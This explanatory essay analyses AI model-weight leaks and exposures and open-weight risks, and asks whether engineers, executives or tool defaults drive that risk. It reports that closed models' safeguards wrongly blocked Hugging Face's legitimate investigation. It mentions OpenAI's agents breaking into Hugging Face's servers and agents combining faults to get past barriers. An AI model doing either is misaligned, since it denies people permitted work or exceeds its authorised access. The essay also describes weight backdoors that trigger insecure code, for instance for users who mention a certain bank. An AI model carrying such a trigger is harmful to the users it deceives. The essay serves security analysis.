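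A single attack may not require much computing. AISI gave closed models up to 100 million tokens for each attempt at breaking into a simulated company network, which cost about $85 at the developers' advertised prices. Someone with leaked weights would probably pay more per token, because a company like Anthropic spreads the cost of its chips over many customers. Running thousands of attacks at once would take far more hardware.

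Hardware also tends to become less of a barrier over time. *Runaway LLaMA* reports that soon after the LLaMA leak, one user ran the largest version on a single data-centre chip. Epoch found in 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the best models from no more than a year earlier. Those were new, smaller models, so the finding doesn't mean that a large leaked model would soon run on a gaming PC. But someone who had the leaked model could use its answers to train a smaller one that would run on a gaming PC.

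### Tampering with widely used models

An exposure could also cause large-scale harm without revealing any weights. If a mistake lets strangers overwrite a popular model, they can replace it with a harmful version. The model doesn't have to be powerful, so its lead over public models doesn't matter. The harm depends on how many people load the file, what their computers can reach, and how soon somebody notices.

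A harmful version of a model can carry malicious code that runs when a user loads the file. Microsoft's exposed link would have let an attacker add such code. A harmful version can also have a backdoor in its weights, so that the model behaves normally until it encounters a particular trigger. For example, a programming model might write insecure code only for users who mention a certain bank. A virus scanner would not detect this backdoor, because the file contains only numbers.

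Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) warn in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that open models are more prone to backdoors because they often pass through many hands, any of which could add one. They report that people were downloading OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b more than 3 million times a month, or about 100,000 times a day. If an attacker replaced a model that popular and nobody noticed for a day, the harmful version could reach tens of thousands of computers, even if many of the downloads were automated repeats.

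Microsoft's image-recognition models had far fewer users, mostly researchers. The exposed tokens for its PC Manager program came closer to a catastrophic exposure, though WinGet's warnings and Microsoft's signing certificate gave users some protection. Neither protection would reveal a backdoor already in a model when its developer approved the file.

### The case for public weights

Many people in the industry think public weights make the world safer overall. In July 2026, more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, signed a letter urging policymakers not to prohibit open-weight models. They conceded that these models have "real and distinct risks", but argued that open models help people find and fix security flaws, and that defenders need models as capable as those attackers use.

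Hugging Face's experience that month supports them. When OpenAI's agents broke into its servers, the company tried to investigate with closed models, but their safeguards wrongly classified the work as an attack and blocked it. It used open-weight models instead. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, thinks systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, a critic quoted in the same article, called this overstated because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, while a hospital can't change its defences that fast.

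AISI worries about misuse but lists other benefits of open models. People can run them without sending private data to another company, and no developer can withdraw a model they depend on. Some safety research, including some of AISI's own, also requires the weights. The libertarian Cato Institute's *Open Source AI May Be a Solution, Not a Threat* denies that open models are inherently more dangerous and argues that government restrictions are the greater risk.

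Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, disagreed with the letter's claim that open weights make it easier to develop safeguards, and thought the opposite at least as likely. In Cybernews' *Open-weight AI models test cybersecurity defenses*, his colleague Guillaume Princen said that open-weight models carry "more risk by definition", and Mazin Gilbert, of the Linux Foundation's Agentic AI Foundation, replied that people can fix flaws that everyone can see. Both sides have money at stake, since Anthropic sells access to closed models and Nvidia sells the chips that people need to run open ones.

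A leak brings only some of the benefits of releasing weights openly. The LLaMA leak helped some independent researchers and programmers, but *Runaway LLaMA* observed that bad actors would use the leaked model while conscientious researchers respected Meta's copyright. Similarly, a hospital's lawyers would probably forbid it to defend itself with a stolen copy of Mythos 5, but legal concerns wouldn't stop a ransomware gang from using one. A leak is therefore likely to do more harm relative to its benefits than a deliberate release of the same model.

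Closed developers can also help defenders without publishing anything. Anthropic gives Mythos 5 to organisations that protect important software, and OpenAI has a similar programme for Astra. But the companies choose which defenders get access, and Hugging Face's difficulties show what can happen to the others.

### Unsolved problems with open-weight models

Casper and colleagues, including researchers from Hugging Face and AISI, accept that open weights have real benefits. But they describe 16 unsolved technical problems in making open-weight models safe, and conclude that enough retraining can undo any model's safeguards.

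The most promising approach they describe is to keep dangerous material out of the training data, so that the model never learns it. Some experiments greatly reduced models' knowledge of dangerous biology this way, and in one, the filtering took less than 1% as much computing power as the training. However, another team found filtering ineffective with gpt-oss. Filtering may also work poorly for hacking, because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge.

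A developer that expects to keep its weights private has less reason to filter out dangerous knowledge, and may want to keep that knowledge for trusted customers, as Anthropic does with Mythos 5.

Public weights have already led to serious harm, though not to the kind of catastrophe a biological weapon would cause. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material.

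The evidence on hacking is more recent and harder to interpret. In October 2026, Epoch reported a research demonstration showing that the open-weight model GLM-5.3 could turn Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users received the updates. It did so for six releases, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each. People called that month "Black October" because so many critical software flaws were disclosed. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, called it the moment when the cyber risks of AI began to materialise. He also thought that security teams' heavy workload looked like a sign of the system working, since they were busy fixing the flaws.

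If open models keep improving at hacking, a leaked model of any given strength will add less to what attackers can already do. A leak would matter most in the months when defenders were using a new closed model to find and fix flaws before attackers had anything as good. It could suddenly end this period, which AISI calls "preparation time".

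## Do engineers or executives determine the risk?

Executives have the most influence when a company gives model weights to outsiders, because they decide whether to share them. Engineers have more direct influence over accidents with the company's own files, such as Microsoft's link and Anthropic's two lapses in March 2026. But the tools those engineers used made the mistakes easier to make, and executives decide how much time and money a company spends on preventing them.

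### Five points of control

A company can cause an exposure, or prevent one, at five points:

- deciding whether copies leave the company, which is usually up to executives or heads of research
- designing tools and their defaults (the settings that apply unless somebody changes them), which is up to engineers or an outside supplier
- setting a permission or packaging a release, which is up to whoever is doing the job that day
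- reviewing warnings, which is up to security staff or a program they run
- responding to an exposure, which is up to security staff, managers and lawyers

The table assigns the known failures to these points.

| Point of control | LLaMA | miqu | Microsoft's 38 TB | Anthropic's web files | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding that copies leave | Meta gave weights to outside applicants | Mistral gave weights to customers | None known | None known | None known |
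| Designing tools and defaults | One link opened all four models | Unknown | Azure allowed broad tokens that administrators couldn't list | Uploads were public unless marked private | The bundler made source maps by default |
| Setting a permission or packaging a release | None known | None known | Somebody opened the whole account, with full control, until 2051 | Staff didn't mark drafts as private | The team did a manual step incorrectly |
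| Reviewing warnings | Unknown | Unknown | The company dismissed an alert | Unknown | Unknown |
| Responding | The link still worked after the torrent appeared | None known | None known | None known | The response to the 2025 leak didn't prevent another |

Most entries name a company or a team because the public accounts rarely identify the person who made the decision. Meta presented LLaMA's application process as company policy. The senators addressed their questions to Zuckerberg, but that doesn't show he chose the process. Mensch blamed a customer's employee for the miqu leak without saying who at Mistral had agreed to send out the weights. An outside supplier built Anthropic's web storage system, and it isn't clear who at Anthropic accepted its default.

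Microsoft said a researcher had "inadvertently included" the token in the link. This description is odd because the account was private and the link needed a token to work. The mistake was in the token's settings. Microsoft didn't say whether a manager had approved the release, who had put the backups in the same account, or who had dismissed the alert.

### The case for everyday practice

A researcher could create the link that exposed Microsoft's files in a web browser and paste it into the download instructions. One extra file exposed Claude Code's source. Neither company mentioned that an executive had approved the link or the file.

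A careful colleague could have caught either error, because the link's address included its permissions and expiry date, and the source map was visible in the package. At Microsoft, a correct decision about a single alert would have ended the exposure sooner.

James Reason, a psychologist who studied accidents, offered an explanation for mistakes like these in *Individual and Collective Mindfulness*, a chapter of his book *The Human Contribution*. He wrote that people are more likely to leave out a step if it comes near the end of a task or after they have achieved the task's main goal. The Microsoft researchers wanted to let people download some models. A link to the whole account did that as well as a link to only those models, so they had no failed download to remind them to check the settings.

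Reason also gave an example of how much one attentive person can do. During a heart operation on a baby, the surgeon forgot to remove a swab. A nurse repeatedly told the team one was missing, but the surgeon ignored her at first. After ten minutes she refused to hand over any more instruments, so the surgeon had to look for the swab and found it.

An engineer who notices something strange in a package may catch a mistake that no automated check looks for. Reason warned that managers who try to eliminate all variation in how people work may also eliminate this kind of protection.

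The nurse succeeded because she could stop the operation. An engineer can stop a release only if the company allows it, and managers usually decide that. Managers also decide whether one employee may share a whole storage account without anyone else's approval.

### The case for executives

LLaMA is the clearest example of a risk that executives controlled. The many-recipients calculation suggests that once Meta had decided to give copies to many researchers, a leak was likely however careful its engineers were. An engineer could have made the links expire sooner, but probably couldn't have decided to keep the weights on Meta's own servers. Mistral took a similar risk with fewer recipients. Mensch said Mistral had trained the model in a hurry to start working with customers, so commercial urgency may have influenced the decision to share the weights.

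Executives also set budgets, deadlines and the number of security staff. Wiz wrote that engineers "race to bring new AI solutions to production". It recommended that companies give security teams more visibility into the work of AI researchers, which a researcher can't arrange alone.

In *Information security considerations for AI and the long term future* (2022), Jeffrey Ladish, then on Anthropic's security team, and Lennart Heim, who worked on AI governance, made a broader argument for spending money on security early. They warned that security is hard to add to a system later and that strong protection takes "investment and difficult tradeoffs". OpenAI made such a tradeoff in the summer of 2026, when it accepted long research delays in return for tighter security, a choice that no individual engineer could have made for the company.

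There is little direct evidence that budgets or deadlines caused companies to expose their own files. Neither Microsoft nor Wiz reported that the researchers were in a hurry or that the security team was understaffed. Wiz's remark about a race is a poor explanation for the original mistake, because the first token went online in July 2020, more than two years before ChatGPT came out. Microsoft's WizardLM team blamed its unfamiliarity with the release process for skipping a required test in 2024.

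### The case for defaults

Perhaps the people who design a tool affect the risk more than the engineers who use it or the executives who run the company. Engineers choose settings one file at a time, and every file whose settings nobody changes keeps the defaults that the designers chose.

Anthropic's web files are the best example. Suppose employees upload 1,000 drafts and forget to choose a privacy setting for 10 of them. Strangers can read those 10 if uploads are public by default but not if they are private by default, even though the employees were just as forgetful.

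Other tools that AI researchers use have had risky defaults too. One commenter on *Information security considerations for AI and the long term*, a copy of Ladish and Heim's post, gave the example of a Python notebook, a program for writing and running code in a web browser. If it accepts commands from the public internet by default, strangers may get in even if the company has secured everything around it well.

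Azure's tokens are a less clear example, because whoever created them could have chosen narrower settings. But Wiz called the use of account tokens the "root cause" of the exposure, because their design made them hard to track.

Microsoft defended the feature but promised to keep building its own safety advice into the default settings for storage accounts, so it evidently thought better defaults would help. It was unusually well placed to provide them because it both owned the tool and employed the researchers. Most companies have to persuade a supplier or find a different tool.

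The bundler's default played a smaller part in the Claude Code leak. *Diving into Claude Code's Source Code Leak*, from Engineer's Codex, reports that Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, blamed a developer error rather than a bug in a tool.

Better defaults would not have prevented the LLaMA and miqu leaks, because somebody published those files on purpose. Even when a leak is accidental, someone at the company usually chooses the tool and can change its settings. That person may well be an engineer, so if defaults matter, that is partly a reason to pay attention to the engineers who set systems up, as well as those who use them every day.

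### Reason's active failures and latent conditions

Reason (2000), in *Human error*, distinguished between active failures and latent conditions. An active failure is a mistake or broken rule by someone directly operating the system, and it immediately triggers the accident. A latent condition is a weakness that an earlier decision left in the system, and it makes the accident possible. Reason used the example of Chernobyl, where the operators broke the plant's procedures and switched off one safety system after another. He thought that people who blame only the operators miss earlier causes in the decisions of designers, builders, procedure writers and senior managers. Even a sensible decision can create a weakness.

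Reason compared an organisation's defences to slices of Swiss cheese. Each slice has holes, and an accident happens when the holes line up. *How Metaphors of Organizational Accidents and Their Graphical Representations Can Guide* explains that the holes include active and latent failures.

In the Microsoft case, the active failures were the overly broad token, its renewal until 2051 and perhaps the dismissed alert. The latent conditions included the private backups in the same account and the lack of any list of tokens. The alert is hard to classify because Microsoft said it had fixed the "root cause" of the dismissal, which sounds more like a flaw in the scanning system, and so a latent condition, than one person's slip.

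According to Reason, the effects of active failures usually don't last long, but this mistake left the account open for years. Once the token was online, it became a latent condition that Microsoft had a long time to find. A company can't predict when an employee will choose the wrong setting, but it can search for existing dangerous tokens and cancel them before anyone uses them.

Reason's theory doesn't establish that executives were to blame. Most of the known latent conditions at Microsoft came from Azure's design or from where someone stored the backups, and neither company said whether an executive was involved in either decision.

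The theory also encourages investigators to look for earlier decisions, and they can find some behind almost every mistake. *A review of accident models and incident analysis techniques* warns that an accident model's assumptions influence what investigators find. It contrasts Reason's model with the domino model from the 1930s, which mostly treats the person as the cause. An investigator using the domino model would probably have focused on the researcher who made the link.

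Cherny's view that the Claude Code leak was never an individual's fault resembles Reason's. In medicine, *No Blame No Gain* argues for moving from a culture of no blame to one of responsibility. It accepts that some mistakes are inevitable in a large system, though no particular one is. For example, giving a patient one dose of a drug can take 80 to 200 steps. If staff do each step correctly 99.9% of the time, and mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one mistake is about 8% for 80 steps and 18% for 200.

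Blaming whoever makes the next mistake would do little to change those numbers, but a company can still hold someone responsible for fixing a weakness it already knows about. Anthropic, for example, had known since February 2025 that a release could expose Claude Code's source.

### Perrow's normal accidents

Charles Perrow, a sociologist at Yale University, was more pessimistic. In his 1984 book *Normal Accidents*, he argued that some systems will have serious accidents however well people manage them. These systems have two properties:

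- interactive complexity, which means that their parts can affect one another in ways that people didn't plan or can't see
- tight coupling, which means that there is no slack between the parts, so a failure in one quickly affects the others

By "normal" he meant that such accidents are inherent in the system, even if they are rare.

Collins quotes one of Perrow's examples in *Charles Perrow's Normal Accidents*. A bundle of wires wore through behind a coffee maker on an airliner flying over Iowa. Current from the coffee maker burned the insulation off several wires, and a circuit breaker that should have cut the power failed. The crew made an emergency landing without flaps or reverse thrust, the brakes caught fire, and the plane ran off the end of the runway. Its designers had presumably never considered that the coffee maker could endanger a landing.

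Perrow called this sort of event a system accident. Psych Safety's *Normal Accidents* explains that in a component-failure accident, by contrast, the failures interact in ways the designers anticipated. The Microsoft exposure looks more like a component-failure accident. Several mistakes combined, but predictably, since a token for a whole account opens everything in it. The coupling was also loose, since Microsoft had almost three years to notice the link.

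Publishing weights leaves much less time to recover. When Microsoft withdrew WizardLM-2 after a few hours, other people had already copied it. Perrow's theory may apply better to AI agents than to signed links. An agent searching for a way past a barrier may combine two small faults that no engineer had considered together, faster than anyone can react.

Perrow's advice is also useful for signed links. He warned that extra safeguards can make a system more complicated and create new ways for it to fail, so he recommended reducing the damage a failure can do. Keeping public files in a separate account is a simple way to do this.

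Perrow didn't think managers were powerless. Collins points out that much of the book criticises management errors and pressure to produce, and concludes that better incentives and competent management could make many of these systems safer.

Perrow also warned about hindsight. A US government department gave a Union Carbide plant a glowing report, but after a gas leak some months later, it called the plant an accident waiting to happen. The mistakes at Microsoft look obvious when listed together, but the people who made them may each have seen only one, months or years apart.

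### Can safety-minded employees reduce the risk?

In *Why we're adding information security to our list of priority career paths*, the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours ranks information security among the most valuable careers it has studied. It says that AI companies often describe security jobs as very important but hard to fill. *Information security careers for GCR reduction* (Zabel and Muehlhauser, 2019) describes a similar problem at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that struggled to hire security experts who weren't already motivated by global catastrophic risks (GCRs). A motivated applicant might therefore fill a job that would otherwise stay empty.

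Bloomfield argues in *80,000 Hours career review* that good security staff can keep one slip from causing a serious breach. The review's example is the 2016 theft of emails from John Podesta, who chaired Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign. Podesta received a fake email warning about his password, and an aide who checked it replied that it was "legitimate". The aide later said he had meant to type "illegitimate". Podesta or one of his staff clicked the link in the email, and Russian hackers got into the account. Requiring a physical security key as well as a password might have protected Podesta despite the typing error.

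Ladish and Heim worried mainly about espionage. They expected governments to try to steal advanced AI, and thought that stopping them would take an extraordinary effort because so many people and so much software are involved. The paper on OpenAI's GPT-3 had 31 authors, for example, and each developer has a laptop and needs some access to the models. Ordinary mistakes also matter to their argument, because an attacker can get in through a badly configured cloud system.

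People outside security teams also help prevent accidental exposure. *We need non cybersecurity people too* argues that IT staff and software engineers also build secure systems. An engineer who maintained Claude Code's packaging process could have prevented the Claude Code leak without any say over Anthropic's strategy. A junior employee could also realistically build a simple check of a package's contents, which can keep working after that employee leaves.

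Employees have much less influence at a company that doesn't care about security. Bloomfield warns that many organisations have security teams mainly to comply with regulations, and that it isn't uncommon for staff to realise they are achieving very little. Staff also can't overrule a decision like Meta's to hand out weights, though they can tell executives how likely a leak is.

A commenter on Ladish and Heim's post worried instead that security is expensive and slows developers down, so dangerous AI might advance faster elsewhere. This is a serious objection to the most demanding protections against governments, but it applies only weakly to a packaging check that takes seconds.

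As AI does more of the work, engineers may influence risk more through the checks and permissions they give it than through their own carefulness. *The head of Claude Code hasn’t ‘written a line of code* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reported in June that Cherny had not written code by hand for eight months, so he had stopped several months before the March leak. That leak came from a manual step in the release process. Automating the step removes one opportunity for human error, but a fault in the automation could affect every release.

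### What Anthropic's two lapses can show

Anthropic's record suggests that safety-minded staff are not enough. The company describes itself as focused on safety, and Ladish worked there when he made his case for better security. It still exposed unpublished web files and Claude Code's source code within a week of each other. Ladish has since left. In a later talk, *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, he said the problem was solvable but would take more work.

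The two lapses don't show how many others Anthropic's staff prevented. Reason's chapter quotes the organisational theorist Karl Weick's description of reliability as "a dynamic non-event". People keep a system safe by constantly making small corrections, but hardly anyone notices when nothing goes wrong.

Suppose safety-minded staff at one company prevent 38 of the 40 lapses it would otherwise have had in a year, while those at another prevent neither of the two it would have had. Both companies end the year with two lapses, so the totals don't show how much difference the staff made.

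If Anthropic's security staff concentrated on model weights because losing them would do the most harm, an occasional mistake with a web page might be a consequence of sensible priorities.

The Claude Code leak repeated a mistake that Anthropic had made once before. That is harder to excuse than having two lapses in a week, which could be bad luck.

A company could measure some of what its staff prevent by counting the releases that its checks blocked and the near misses that employees reported. Reason wrote that the most safety-conscious organisations praise or even reward people for reporting their own errors. Doing the same would make the count of near misses more complete. The company could also plant harmless mistakes, such as a fake password in a package, and record what share its staff and software caught. This would give a rough estimate of how well its defences work, though real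 mistakes may be harder to spot than the ones it thought to plant.
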